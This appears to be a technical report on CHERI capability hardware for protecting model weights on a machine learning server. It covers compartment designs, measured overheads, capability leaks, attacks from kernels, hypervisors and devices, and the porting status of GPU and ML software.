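Copying a small upload into the region takes little time, but copying large buffers might take long enough to matter. The server can't just widen the DDC to reach a buffer elsewhere, because a DDC covers one contiguous range and would include everything in between. Kressel, Lefeuvre and Olivier (2023), in *Software Compartmentalization Trade-Offs with Hardware Capabilities*, compared two ways around this limit on Morello.

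One option is to pass the confined code a capability to the shared buffer. The code can then use the buffer but not the memory around it, even though the buffer lies outside the DDC's bounds. However, a programmer has to mark the pointer as a capability in the source code, along with every pointer derived from it. Kressel and colleagues consider this practical for one or a few functions but too laborious for large components. An operator who has only the binary cannot make these changes.

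The other way to share data is to put all of it between two compartments in memory and extend both DDCs over it. The programmer then only has to annotate the shared variables where the program declares or allocates them. But both compartments can access all of the shared data at any time, with no bounds around individual objects, so an overflow in one shared buffer can corrupt the next. The method also works for only two compartments, because a third could not border on the same shared area.

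CAP-VMs instead hides capabilities behind a file-like interface. When a program in one cVM reads from what looks like a file, a driver in the same cVM uses a capability to copy the data directly from another cVM's memory. Since confined code has no permission to store capabilities in memory, the monitor can withdraw access by destroying the driver and clearing a few registers. It does not need to sweep memory for stale copies the way CheriBSD does for freed heap blocks. Programs that share data this way must use the new interface, so the "unmodified" claim applies only to programs that don't.

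### Measured costs from 2022 to 2025

The overhead of hybrid compartments depends on how often a program crosses the boundary and how much data it copies each time. Sartakov's and Kressel's groups both measured this. *Enabling Security on the Edge* (Ferraro, Bastoni and colleagues, 2025) later used a modified version of the CAP-VMs monitor to isolate a network stack, the software that turns a program's data into packets and back.

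| Study | Platform | Workload | Baseline | Overhead | Changes to the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sartakov and colleagues | CHERI RISC-V core on a reprogrammable chip, 100 MHz | Python program with its encryption library in a separate cVM | Same program without isolation | Throughput 7% lower for encryption and 12% lower for decryption, with 32 KB buffers | Python and the library exchange data through the new interface |
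| Sartakov and colleagues | Four-core RISC-V board without CHERI, 1.2 GHz | NGINX web server with a Redis data store | Docker containers | None: median latency 20–40% lower | Both programs use the new interface in place of sockets |
| Kressel and colleagues | Morello, 2.5 GHz | Five functions of the libsodium cryptography library | Same system without compartments | 0.14–12.2% | Functions of 11 to 141 lines, an hour or two each |
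| Kressel and colleagues | Morello, 2.5 GHz | SQLite database with the filesystem code in its own compartment, 5,000 insertions | Same system without compartments | 119.9% | Annotations, a couple of days' work |
| Ferraro and colleagues | Morello with CheriBSD | iperf3, a network speed test, on a gigabit card | Ordinary processes without CHERI | Same bandwidth; about 125 to 200 ns more per write | 152 lines of the F-Stack network library, or 0.99% |

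The CAP-VMs figures are now mainly of historical interest. Morello boards were not yet available, so the group used a slow single-core prototype for some tests and a conventional RISC-V board for others. On the conventional board they replaced the capability instructions with ordinary ones, which imitates the design's performance overhead but enforces nothing. The gain over Docker came largely from copying data twice instead of four times, so it reflects the new interface more than the isolation. Small transfers did much worse, with an overhead of about 100% for 16-byte buffers.

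Kressel's group measured switches between compartments on real CHERI hardware. A switch usually took fewer than 400 cycles (160 ns at 2.5 GHz), but took 900 to 1,000 cycles when the switching code was not in the cache. The results in the table vary because some programs switched more often than others. SQLite switched about 2.5 times per thousand instructions because nearly every insertion calls the filesystem.

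The overhead also depended on where the boundary was placed. The 12.2% overhead came from isolating one encryption function that kept calling a small helper across the boundary, and it fell once the helper was isolated too. The example server would enter its decompression library only once per upload, so a few hundred cycles would hardly be noticeable.

Compartmentalized SQLite still ran the benchmark 1.4 times as fast as SQLite on Debian Linux on the same board. The comparison is loose because Kressel's group ran the compartmentalized version on FlexOS, a minimal system that shares one address space with the application, whereas every system call on Debian crosses into a separate kernel.

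The network results are encouraging, but the test was undemanding. In one arrangement, Ferraro's group gave each of two applications a complete network stack inside its own compartment. In another, the application and the network stack had separate compartments, and a write crossed between them through a marked buffer pointer. When two applications competed for a single network stack, each write took about 19,000 ns longer because of waiting for the stack's lock, not because of capability checks. Together, the two applications still filled the link.

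The 125 ns in the first arrangement also includes time spent on the measurement itself, because a cVM has to leave its compartment to read the clock. A full 1,500-byte packet takes 12,000 ns to send at 1 Gbit/s, so 125 ns is only about 1% of the sending time. At 400 Gbit/s, a more likely speed for a machine learning host, the same packet takes 30 ns. The overhead might then limit bandwidth unless each call carried much more data.

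None of these studies included a GPU workload or anything of comparable size. They do show that confining legacy code works on a real CHERI processor and can add little overhead where calls are infrequent. Ferraro's group also altered their applications to access memory outside their compartments, and the processor raised an exception as intended.

### The move to pure-capability compartments

Some work on hybrid compartments has continued. *Compartmentalising eBPF with Morello* (Leaf, 2024) drafts a way to confine eBPF programs, which users load into the Linux kernel. The kernel checks these small programs before running them, but attackers who got past the check have been able to read and write kernel memory. In a hybrid compartment, the same accesses would fault.

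However, CHERI's own developers have published more recently on compartments for pure-capability code. CheriBSD's dynamic linker, which loads a program's shared libraries and connects the calls between them, can put each library in its own compartment. Each library then gets a separate stack and is meant to reach only the functions and variables it declared when it was built. Gao, Baldwin and colleagues report in *Efficient linkage-based compartmentalization on CHERI* that large applications such as Chromium regularly run with more than 500 compartments in one process. They tested thousands of C and C++ programs, and only the V8 JavaScript engine needed source changes, which came to fewer than 300 lines.

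That is far less work per compartment than in Kressel's study, but the program must already be pure-capability. An operator with a legacy binary and no source code can't use this approach. The 2022–2025 experiments remain the most relevant evidence for such an operator, who would be relying on a technique that fewer people now develop.

### Capabilities that leak between compartments

Compartments of either kind fail if confined code obtains a capability it should not have. *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues, January 2026) looks for such leaks in the two main operating systems for Morello. It assumes an attacker who already runs code of their choice inside an unprivileged library, for example because somebody tampered with the library before the operator installed it. The attacker wants a secret belonging to the main program or to another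 library in the same process. They may call common library functions, but attacks through direct system calls are out of scope. The paper also assumes that the hardware works correctly.

They found two classes of leak. In one, the dynamic linker returned a reference to its own internal records, which contained capabilities to every loaded library and to the main program. In the other, software left capabilities on the stack or in freed heap memory, where the malicious library could later retrieve them. A single leaked capability can be serious, because it may cover memory that stores other capabilities, which may in turn give access to more.

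On Morello Linux, which had few defences beyond capabilities, all four of the group's attacks worked. On CheriBSD, separate stacks stopped the attack on old stack data, and revocation of freed memory stopped a malicious library from keeping a pointer to a block that the main program later reused. The linker leak and the search of uncleared heap memory still worked. In a test program with compartments switched on, the malicious library recovered a private encryption key that the main program had never shared with it.

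The proposed fixes are all in software:

- The linker could seal the reference it returns, so that only the linker can look inside.
- The allocator could clear memory before handing it out again, which would slow allocation down.
- Trusted and untrusted code could use separate allocators, which would take more memory.
- Each compartment could have its own stack, as on CheriBSD.

Sealing protects data only if the capability that unseals it stays secret. In an example program for Morello Linux, Guzairov and colleagues found that capability in leftover stack memory and used it to unseal the data.

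They conclude that the fault lies with the operating systems, compilers and linkers, not the architecture. This seems right, since the processor enforced every capability correctly and the software had given the wrong ones away. But the distinction helps an operator only a little, because even though the hardware guarantees that nobody can forge a capability, a compartment's isolation still depends on all the trusted software that handles capabilities for it.

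CheriBSD's manual page for library compartments, *compartmentalization, c18n*, calls them experimental and warns that they do not yet isolate compartments completely. It lists access to the linker's privileged data as a known problem and says that any compartment can currently reach another's thread-local variables (data kept separately for each thread). Its threat model excludes supply-chain attacks on build systems but includes attackers who gain full control of a library through an existing bug, so access to the linker's data matters even under the developers' own assumptions.

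According to the July 2026 release notes (CheriBSD, 2026), the system now always wraps function pointers that pass between compartments, and a new format for thread-local data should allow a future release to separate that data. The same notes describe the feature as "neither complete nor intended to be secure", so relying on it to protect weights would be premature.

The analysis did not test hybrid compartments, so it is less informative about them. A DDC that does not permit loading capabilities, together with a private linker and heap, would remove most of the paths that Guzairov's group used. But confined code in CAP-VMs can load capabilities, because it needs sealed capabilities to call out. A badly written monitor could leak a wider capability in the same way.

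### How the isolation methods compare

The operator of the example server could also run the decompression library in a separate process or virtual machine, both of which work on today's hardware.

| | Hybrid compartment | Pure-capability compartment | Separate process | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs legacy binaries | Yes, usually with an adapted C library | No | Yes | Yes, with their operating system |
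| Granularity | One contiguous region | Single objects | Pages | Pages |
| Switching | Through a gate; under 400 cycles in the usual case on Morello | Through code that the linker supplies, without entering the kernel | Through the kernel, with a change of page tables | Through the hypervisor or a virtual network |
| Sharing | Copies, an overlapping region or marked pointers | Capabilities to single objects | Copies through the kernel, or shared pages | Network messages, or shared pages |
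| Trusted code | Gate or monitor, and the kernel | Kernel, dynamic linker, C and C++ runtimes, threading library | Kernel | Hypervisor and the software that manages it |

Switching speed is the clearest advantage of the two CHERI methods. CheriBSD's developers have also built experimental processes that share an address space and use capabilities to stay separate. The University of Cambridge's *CHERI Software Compartmentalization* reports that, in early measurements on reprogrammable chips, switching and communication were 10 to 100 times faster than with ordinary processes. CheriBSD's *Userlevel software compartmentalization (experimental)* notes that this version exists only in a development branch.

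CHERI compares less favourably on trusted code. A hybrid compartment and a separate process both depend on the kernel, and the compartment also depends on the gate. However, confined code in a design like CAP-VMs can reach the kernel only through the monitor's 40 or so calls, whereas an ordinary process can make any system call unless the operator filters them. That monitor has about 5,300 lines of code, few enough for a careful review, but the CheriBSD kernel beneath it is far larger. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who breaks that kernel still has to get through the hypervisor, which usually offers a narrower interface.

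Compartments within one process are also vulnerable to side channels, which leak data through timing or shared processor state. Sartakov and colleagues left side channels out of their analysis and noted that CHERI has no special mechanism against them. An attacker in the decompression library might learn something about the weights without holding a capability to them, although extracting gigabytes of weights this way would be slow.

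Intel's memory protection keys also provide some in-process isolation, without CHERI. Each page is labeled with one of up to 16 keys, and a program can switch access to a key on or off without calling the kernel. In Kressel's SQLite test with three compartments, this had slightly less overhead than CHERI. But code inside a compartment can change the key settings, so the operator needs a trusted compiler or a checking tool to keep the instruction that does this out of the binary. A narrowed DDC needs no such check, because the confined code has no wider capability to install.

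For a library that the server calls once per upload, a separate process is probably the better choice today. It uses mature software, and the extra microseconds per call would not matter. A hybrid compartment becomes attractive when calls are so frequent that the added delay matters, or when moving the library into another process would mean rewriting the program around it.

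## What if the kernel, hypervisor or devices beneath pure-capability programs stay legacy?

Suppose the operator of the example server has removed the legacy library, so that every pointer in the process is a capability, and the remaining code has no bugs. The weights are still in a 1 GiB buffer at 0x40000000, and the server guards the one capability that covers them. But other parts of the machine can also access that memory. The kernel decides which physical memory the buffer's address refers to, and a hypervisor can change this without involving the kernel. Network cards, disks and GPUs can read physical memory without the CPU executing a load instruction.

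### One program over two kernels

The kernel beneath a pure-capability program needs some changes, because an unmodified kernel would save the program's registers as plain integers when switching to another program, destroying the capabilities in them. Here, a "legacy kernel" means one with just enough changes to support capabilities in its programs, while nearly all of its own code uses integer pointers.

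CheriBSD's hybrid kernel lets programs use capabilities but makes relatively little use of them itself, according to Watson, Clarke and colleagues in *Getting Started with CheriBSD 25.03*. In the pure-capability kernel, every pointer is a capability, which protects parts such as the network stack from their own memory bugs. Both kernels run legacy and pure-capability processes, so an operator can convert the kernel and the programs separately.

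At the system-call boundary, both kernels access a pure-capability program's memory only through the program's own capabilities, as described earlier for CheriABI. The hybrid kernel can do this because its developers concentrated on marking the pointers at that boundary. Arm (2020) planned the same restriction for Linux, and Brodsky (2020), who presented the work, gave the confused deputy problem as the reason.

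The kernel also hands out capabilities. When a program requests memory with `mmap`, the kernel returns a capability bounded to the new mapping. To change an existing mapping, the program must present a capability for that mapping, according to slides from BSDCan, a conference for BSD developers. Without this rule, a compartment with no access to the weights could ask the kernel to replace the pages that hold them.

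These rules limit what a program can request from the kernel, but they don't limit an attacker who has corrupted the kernel. *Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions* (Watson, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) describes how, on a system call or interrupt, the processor replaces the program's PCC with one reserved for the kernel and makes a separate data capability available. A hybrid kernel needs very wide authority at this point because most of its loads and stores use integer addresses.

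### From a kernel bug to the weights

FreeBSD's kernel maps all physical memory into a region of its own address space called the *direct map*, so it can reach any physical page by adding a fixed offset. If the weights start at physical address 0x200000000 and the direct map starts at *D*, the kernel can read the first weight at *D* + 0x200000000. In a hybrid kernel, an attacker who controls the address of one kernel read can therefore copy the weights. The server's capability doesn't prevent this, because the kernel doesn't use it.

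An attacker who can only write to kernel memory can still read the weights by changing the page tables, which record the physical page behind each virtual page. Suppose the attacker also runs an ordinary process with a page at virtual address 0x30000000, and the weights start at physical address 0x200000000. The attacker uses the kernel bug to point that page's entry at the weights. Once the processor has dropped its cached copy of the old entry, loads from the page return the first 4,096 bytes of the weights. Each load passes its capability check because the process holds a valid capability for the virtual address, which the processor checks before translating it.

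The same trick could undermine the server's own pointers. Watson, Neumann and colleagues note that tags belong to physical memory, so a page keeps its tags wherever the kernel maps it. But a capability contains virtual addresses and does not record which process they refer to. The attacker could allocate 1 GiB at 0x40000000 in their own process and get a genuine capability for it. They could then map one of the server's pages into their process and overwrite one of the server's pointers with that capability. The server would load it with its tag set, and in the server's address space it would cover the weights. The attacker could therefore give the server a capability it should never have received, without forging one.

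The server's protection against stale pointers also depends on the kernel, which sweeps memory to revoke old capabilities. If an attacker made the kernel skip a page, stale pointers in that page would still work.

### How much a pure-capability kernel helps

In a pure-capability kernel, an overflow in a network buffer can't reach a page table, because the buffer's capability doesn't cover the table. In *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) classified 439 known Linux and FreeBSD kernel vulnerabilities by effect and judged whether a pure-capability kernel would block each one.

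| Effect of the flaw | Number | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|
| Access outside an object's bounds | 94 | Yes |
| Use of an invalid pointer, most often null | 60 | Yes |
| Use of memory after it has been freed | 113 | Only with revocation in the kernel |
| Use of uninitialised memory | 31 | No |
| Missing or wrong access control | 36 | No |
| Others, including hangs, resource leaks and double frees | 105 | No |

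This comes to 35% without revocation and 61% with it. The lower figure applies for now because CheriBSD's kernel lacks revocation. Li and colleagues are unsure whether kernel revocation can be practical. Kernels allocate and free memory very often, as Linux's network code does for every packet, and a sweep would have to pause the whole system.

The percentages cover all kinds of harm, including crashes, so they are an imperfect guide to whether weights stay secret. Using a null pointer often crashes a conventional kernel too, and resource leaks, hangs and deliberate kernel panics also mostly affect availability. Excluding these four groups leaves 317 flaws. A pure-capability kernel would block 94 of them (30%) without revocation and 207 (65%) with it. These figures are rough because some of the 317 may also only cause crashes.

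The pure-capability kernel also has some very wide capabilities. A driver often has to turn a physical address into a pointer, and the usual macro for this returns a capability to the entire direct map. CheriBSD's developers added a version that covers a single page, but Li and colleagues found that only 107 of 401 uses had been switched to it. An overflow through one of the remaining wide pointers could still reach the weights.

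*Securing Monolithic Kernels using Compartmentalization* (2024) notes that CheriBSD did not use its capabilities to separate parts of the kernel from one another. An attacker who ran code in one driver would therefore probably gain control of the rest of the kernel.

Converting the kernel took less work than its size might suggest. Li and colleagues put it at seven months and about 16,850 changed lines, and many drivers needed only a couple of lines each. The Linux work is less mature, although Edge (2025) reports in *CHERI with a Linux on top* that developers had version 6.16 running as a pure-capability kernel by August 2025.

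### A hypervisor has the same powers one layer down

If the server runs in a virtual machine, its virtual addresses are translated twice. The guest's kernel controls the first translation, which produces what the guest treats as a physical address. The hypervisor controls the second, which turns that into a real physical address.

A bug in a legacy hypervisor therefore allows the same page-table attack from another virtual machine. The attacker changes a second-stage entry so that one of their own guest's pages points to the weights. This works even if the server's kernel is pure-capability and free of bugs. A hypervisor also usually maps guest memory itself so that it can emulate disks and network cards, so a bug that lets the attacker choose what the hypervisor reads might be enough.

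Like a kernel, a hypervisor needs some changes before it can run pure-capability guests, because it must save their full registers and preserve tags when it moves their memory. CheriBSD's version of the bhyve hypervisor can host CHERI guests, but it works only on Morello, and Watson, Clarke and colleagues describe it as experimental. RISC-V International also lists CHERI support for its hypervisor extension as experimental.

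Recompiling a hypervisor in pure-capability form would block the same kinds of bug as in a kernel, but the hypervisor would still need authority over every guest. Bhyve, for example, has its own root capabilities, with wide access to the virtual address space. It also runs inside a host operating system, so the guests depend on that system's kernel as well. (Confidential computing, which encrypts a guest's memory to keep the hypervisor out, takes a different approach.)

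### Devices read and write without capabilities

Most fast devices use direct memory access (DMA). Before a network card can receive a packet, its driver writes the address and length of an empty buffer into the card's registers. When the packet arrives, the card writes it to that address by itself and then interrupts the CPU.

The network card writes the packet's bytes to memory by DMA, so the CPU's capability checks never apply to them. CheriBSD's developers adapted the kernel's DMA setup functions to accept capabilities from drivers, but the card still receives a plain integer address. If the card is faulty, or an attacker controls its firmware, it can use a different address.

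This matters less if the CPU does the copying. Li and colleagues describe a FreeBSD driver for USB network adapters that copied packets without checking the adapter's reported length against the buffer's size. A malicious adapter could report a false length and make the kernel write past the end of the buffer. A pure-capability kernel would stop that copy because the CPU performs it through a bounded capability. Capabilities would not stop an adapter that could write directly to the wrong address.

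If a device could overwrite a stored capability without clearing its tag, it could write 16 bytes that describe a capability to all of memory, and the CPU would accept them as genuine. The CHERI Alliance's *Guide to incorporating CHERI at the SoC Level* (2025) therefore requires that only CHERI-enabled components can set tags and that writes by any other device clear them. Hardware in front of the memory enforces this, so the device doesn't have to change. The CHERI implementation that *TechReport* (2026) describes, built in the gem5 hardware simulator, follows the same rule and leaves most devices unchanged.

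The tags also need protection from devices. Ordinary memory chips have no spare bits for tags, so many designs reserve a region of memory to store them. In the gem5 design, this region takes up 0.85% of memory, and each 64-byte line in it holds the tags for 8 KiB of data. If a device could write to the region directly, it could set 512 tags by writing one line.

Clearing tags protects capabilities but not ordinary data, so a device could still overwrite the server's user number or read the weights.

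On most servers, an input-output memory-management unit (IOMMU) translates the addresses that devices use and blocks access to any page that the kernel has not mapped for the device. If the kernel never maps the weights for the network card, the card can't read them. The IOMMU is the main protection against devices on a CHERI machine, as on a conventional one.

Like the MMU, the IOMMU works in whole pages. If a 1,500-byte packet buffer shares a 4,096-byte page with other data, the network card can also reach the other 2,596 bytes. The kernel can avoid this by giving each buffer its own page, which takes more memory.

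In *Adaptive CHERI Compartmentalization for Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2025), Cheng, Markettos and colleagues compare the IOMMU with the IOPMP, a RISC-V unit. The IOPMP can limit a device to exact bytes, but its implementations may support fewer than twenty regions. Their prototype checks an accelerator's accesses against capabilities from the CPU, but they exclude GPUs and assume the kernel and driver are trustworthy.

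The IOMMU also depends on the kernel, which writes its tables. An attacker who can write to a legacy kernel's memory could map the weights for the network card and, if they also controlled the card, use it to send the weights out. A pure-capability kernel would block many of the bugs that make this possible, but it wouldn't help if a driver mistakenly requested too large a mapping, because that request would be valid. Either kind of kernel also has to map the weights for devices that need them, such as GPUs.

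### Firmware and management processors

The boot firmware starts with the root capabilities, and on many processors part of it stays in memory after startup and later runs with more privilege than the kernel. If that part is legacy code with a full-range DDC, a bug in it could expose everything the CPU can address.

CHERI also requires the firmware or kernel to clear memory after a reset, before untrusted code can use it. Otherwise, memory may contain leftover or random tags, and a stray tag could turn old data into a valid capability.

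Servers usually also have a management controller, a small separate computer through which administrators can restart or update the machine remotely. Whether it can read the host's memory depends on the board. If it is connected as an ordinary device, the IOMMU may be able to restrict it, but a hardware debug connection might bypass the IOMMU. A controller that can replace the boot firmware can take over the host at the next restart, even without direct access to memory.

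Morello boards have two management microcontrollers, but there is hardly any public analysis of what such processors could do to a CHERI host, so an operator would have to investigate each board. Converting a controller's software to pure-capability code could make the controller harder to attack, but an attacker who got in anyway, for example with a stolen administrator's password, would have the same access to the host as before.

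### The rule about authority from below

In all these cases, **a component's guarantee holds only if everything with authority over its memory also behaves correctly.** Authority includes indirect control, such as the ability to change a page table, an IOMMU mapping or the boot firmware. The *trusted computing base* is the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a security property to hold. For the secrecy of the server's weights, it includes the kernel, any hypervisor, the firmware and every device that can reach the weights.

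A small legacy hypervisor without exploitable bugs would leave the server's guarantee intact, but a pure-capability kernel can still break it with a logic error. Li and colleagues mention a missing permission check in FreeBSD that let a process inside a jail, FreeBSD's form of container, change its root directory to one outside the jail. CHERI would not have blocked this, because no memory access was invalid.

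The rule also doesn't make the server depend on every program on the machine. Bugs in a legacy process with no authority over the server's memory don't expose the weights, as long as the kernel and the layers under it contain the damage.

### Footholds and reachable bugs

Pure-capability programs can still help protect a machine with a legacy kernel. A single kernel bug can undo their protection, but an attacker first has to reach the bug, and often needs control of a program on the machine to do so.

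In one FreeBSD vulnerability that Li and colleagues describe, the kernel measured a buffer that a program had supplied and then copied it. If the program swapped in a smaller buffer between the two steps, the kernel read past the end. Exploiting this requires precisely timed system calls, so an attacker who can only upload files to the server would first have to take over a process, perhaps through an overflow in the parser. If the parser is pure-capability code, the overflow will most likely crash it, and the attacker won't be able to reach the kernel bug.

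This is a strong reason to convert programs that handle hostile input even if the kernel has to wait. Watson, Neumann and colleagues suggest early deployment in decompression, protocol parsing and image processing. Their suggestions also include kernels and hypervisors, which fits the rule about authority from below.

The argument doesn't cover kernel bugs that outsiders can trigger directly. Li and colleagues describe such bugs in FreeBSD's handling of IPsec, a protocol for encrypted network traffic, and in its reassembly of IPv6 packets. The kernel may process a malicious packet before any pure-capability program receives it. Switching off unneeded protocols reduces this exposure, but a server that takes requests over a network can't eliminate it.

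It also gives little protection against attackers who can already run code on the machine, such as another customer in a neighbouring virtual machine, an employee with an account or the author of a malicious software package. They can attack the kernel or hypervisor directly, without first exploiting a memory bug in the server.

The order of conversion should therefore depend on who else can run code on the host. On a machine that runs only the operator's own software, the process that holds the weights should probably be converted first, along with any that parse hostile input. An attacker who takes over the process with the weights doesn't need a kernel bug to steal them. On a shared machine, converting the kernel and hypervisor is at least as urgent.

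CheriBSD already has a pure-capability kernel, so an operator there may not have to run a legacy one. A more likely obstacle is a driver that its vendor supplies only as a legacy binary, which can't link directly into a pure-capability kernel.

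## Which parts of a machine learning host would probably stay legacy?

A GPU server runs much software that its operator did not write and often cannot recompile. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a mix of proprietary and open-source layers. Firmware starts and manages the machine. Vendor toolkits, such as Nvidia's CUDA and AMD's ROCm, let programs use the GPUs. Frameworks such as PyTorch build and run models on those toolkits, and schedulers such as Kubernetes and Slurm assign work to machines.

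The table gives the likely outcome for each layer if CHERI servers went on sale and an operator adopted them within a few years. "Converted" means recompiled as pure-capability code. Verdicts marked "inferred" are based mainly on who holds the source and on experience with similar software, while the others are based on a working port. "None known" means that a port may still exist, published or not.

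| Component | Language | Source | Privilege | Access to weights | Known CHERI port | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot firmware (UEFI) | C | Partly open; board makers add closed code | Above the kernel | Indirect, through control of the machine | None for UEFI; early port of the simpler U-Boot | Likely legacy (inferred) |
| Management controller firmware | C, C++ | Varies by board | Separate processor | Indirect, through the boot firmware | None known | Likely legacy (inferred) |
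| Hypervisor | C | Open for KVM and bhyve | Above guest kernels | Through guest memory | Experimental bhyve on Morello | Uncertain (inferred) |
| Kernel | C, some Rust | Open | Kernel | Through the page tables | CheriBSD; Linux in development | Likely converted |
| GPU kernel driver | C | Varies by vendor | Kernel | Sets up transfers to the GPU | None known for data-centre GPUs | Uncertain (inferred) |
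| GPU runtime and libraries | C, C++ | Closed for CUDA, mostly open for ROCm | Same as the server process | Direct | None known | Likely legacy (inferred) |
| Ordinary network stack | C | Open | Kernel | When weights arrive over the network | Part of CheriBSD's kernel | Likely converted |
| Remote-memory stack | C | Mostly open | Kernel and user | When weights arrive over the network | None known | Uncertain (inferred) |
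| Container tools | Go | Open | Usually administrator | Through files and control of processes | None; Go itself needs a port | Likely legacy (inferred) |
| Python and native extensions | C, C++, some Fortran | Mostly open | Same as the server process | Direct | MicroPython; similar work on Ruby | Uncertain (inferred) |
| Just-in-time compilers | C++ | Mostly open | Same as the server process | Direct | JavaScript engines, but not LLVM's | Likely legacy at first (inferred) |
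| Machine learning framework | C++, Python | Open | Same as the server process | Direct | llama.cpp; none known for PyTorch | Uncertain (inferred) |
| Serving program and parsers | Python, C++, Rust | Operator's own, or open | User | Direct if they share the server process | Many comparable programs | Likely converted if separate from the GPU runtime (inferred) |
| Monitoring agents | Go, C, C++ | Mixed | Often administrator | Not needed, but often possible | The DTrace tracing tool on CheriBSD | Likely legacy (inferred) |

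### One library can decide for the whole process

A typical inference server puts many of these components into a single process. The serving program is often written in Python, so the process contains the Python interpreter. The interpreter loads PyTorch, and PyTorch loads the vendor's GPU runtime. Pure-capability code cannot link directly with legacy libraries, so either all of these components use the same binary interface or somebody writes a translation layer between them.

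Only the vendor can recompile a closed GPU runtime, and it has little reason to do so before CHERI servers exist. If the runtime stays legacy, the easiest way to keep the server working would be to build Python and PyTorch, which share its process, as legacy code too. This is partly why it is uncertain whether they would be converted. If the operator moved the runtime into its own process, the rest could be converted, but someone would have to change how PyTorch reaches the GPU. ROCm is a better prospect for conversion than CUDA, because outsiders could in principle recompile most of it.

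Plug-ins cause the same trouble on a smaller scale. Python packages often contain C or C++ code, which users usually install as ready-made binaries. A pure-capability interpreter cannot load these binaries, so someone has to rebuild each one. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (Faily, 2025), a UK defence study, describes a team that could not install a Python package because it needed NumPy and SciPy, two standard numerical libraries that nobody had ported to CheriBSD at the time.

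A dependency can delay the porting of a package even if the finished program never uses it. According to the FreeBSD Foundation's *CheriBSD ports* (2023), many packages required others that developers had not yet adapted to CHERI. For example, two common build systems, Meson and Ninja, depend on Python. CheriBSD's package-building tools could not mix the two binary interfaces in one build, so a simple C library might have needed a Python port before it could be compiled.

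Operators may also prefer the legacy version because more people have tested it. CheriBSD's *Limitations of packages*, from a 2023 release, warns that its pure-capability packages compile but that developers had tested only a limited set. It suggests that the hybrid version of a package might be better for critical operations. The packages have probably improved since then, but an operator who mainly wants to keep the service running could still prefer the hybrid version of a less common library.

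### Pointer tricks in interpreters

Most application code needs few changes. Edge reports that the KDE desktop needed changes to only 0.02% of its code. Davis writes that well-written C often needs none, and gives OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login program, as an example. Interpreters take more work because their code often relies on pointers being ordinary integers.

Liu, Yamazaki and Ugawa (2026), in *Pitfalls in VM Implementation on CHERI*, ported CRuby, the standard interpreter for the Ruby language, to an emulated CHERI-RISC-V processor. CRuby is a useful comparison for CPython, the standard Python interpreter, because both are large C programs that support many native extensions. Several of its habits failed in pure-capability code:

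- To find objects that are still in use, CRuby took the address of a local variable and stepped from there through the rest of the stack. The compiler gives that address bounds that cover only the one variable, so the second step faulted.
- CRuby packed a small identifier into the top bits of each object's header. When the header became a capability, those bits held bounds and permissions instead.
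- CRuby converted a pointer to a plain integer, subtracted an offset to find the start of the surrounding structure, and converted the result back. The new pointer had no tag.

The group fixed the stack scan by deriving its pointer from the stack pointer, whose bounds cover the whole stack. They used fixed-width integers for packed data and a capability-sized integer type for pointer arithmetic. In total they changed 464 lines in 40 files, about 0.077% of the code.

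The port passes 29,609 of CRuby's 34,046 tests. Most of the failures come from one crashing test program and a missing library, but 688 have no known cause. The port also leaves out CRuby's just-in-time compilers and its foreign function interface, which Ruby programs use to call C libraries. Machine learning programs in Python depend heavily on calls to native libraries, so the result is better evidence about the core of an interpreter than about a whole Python inference server.

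Even the converted interpreter gets less protection than "pure-capability" might suggest, because each Ruby value has the bounds of its whole heap page. Liu and colleagues leave tighter bounds to future work. Tighter bounds would break a common allocator technique, which is to round an object's address down to the start of its block and read the block's header there. CPython's small-object allocator also does this, so its porters would have to either keep wide bounds or give the allocator a separate, wider capability for deriving the header's address.

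CHERI does make one part of an interpreter simpler. CRuby's garbage collector scans the stack for values that look like pointers and sometimes treats an integer as one. On a CHERI processor, it can check the tag instead. In one set of tests, 350 such integers passed the old check.

Developers have also ported MicroPython, a small Python interpreter for microcontrollers, to CHERI, as Lowther, Jacob and Singer describe in *Morello MicroPython*. The port shows that the Python language itself is not an obstacle, but MicroPython can't load extensions written for CPython, including PyTorch.

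### Code that programs generate as they run

A just-in-time (JIT) compiler writes machine instructions into memory while a program runs and then jumps to them. Recompiling a JIT compiler for CHERI doesn't change the instructions it writes. If those instructions still use integer addresses, they will fail in a process whose DDC is null. Developers therefore have to rewrite the code generator, including every place where it assumes that a pointer takes 8 bytes.

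JIT compilers can be ported to pure-capability CHERI. Liu and colleagues' survey of earlier ports includes JavaScriptCore, a production JavaScript engine, together with its JIT compiler. But machine learning software often uses LLVM to generate code, and Randal, Almatary and colleagues write in *CHERI Roadmap for Linux* that LLVM can compile pure-capability programs but does not yet run as one. They think the lack of a pure-capability LLVM JIT probably blocks much other software.

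PyTorch can use Triton, a compiler that relies on LLVM to produce GPU code inside the running process. An operator could switch Triton off and accept slower models, or compile the models beforehand on another machine. The second option would also remove a large body of C++ from the process that holds the weights, which might be worth doing anyway.

Linux has a similar problem with eBPF programs. Edge reports that the eBPF compiler does not support capabilities, and that developers still have to decide how to treat existing binaries. Monitoring agents often use eBPF to watch network traffic and system calls. Their makers would have to adapt both the agent and the eBPF programs it loads, so an agent supplied only as a binary will probably stay legacy.

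### The state of Linux around the server

CheriBSD is the most complete CHERI operating system, but GPU vendors mainly support Linux for machine learning. Randal and colleagues' roadmap for the CHERI Alliance lists what Linux still lacks. It classifies a server Linux distribution as a research task, and desktop and embedded versions as engineering.

Nobody had started on CHERI support for UEFI, the standard boot firmware on servers. This could matter a good deal, because Guo and Tomlinson rank attacks on firmware among the most significant threats to AI data centres. U-Boot, a simpler boot loader common on embedded devices, had an early CHERI version for RISC-V. KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, ran only legacy guests on Morello.

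Docker and Podman, the usual tools for building and running containers, depend on Go, which has no CHERI version. According to the roadmap, they need a CHERI-enabled Go compiler. Leaving these tools as legacy code may be less harmful than it sounds, because Go checks array bounds itself. But they often run with administrator rights, so a logic error in one could still expose the server.

The fast network software of a machine learning cluster is harder to judge. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets a network card copy data into another machine's memory without involving its CPU. Randal and colleagues say that RDMA's effect on tags needs careful analysis. They also say that servers may need DPDK, a set of libraries that lets programs handle packets without going through the kernel. Both have open source code, so whether they stay legacy depends mostly on funding for the porting work.

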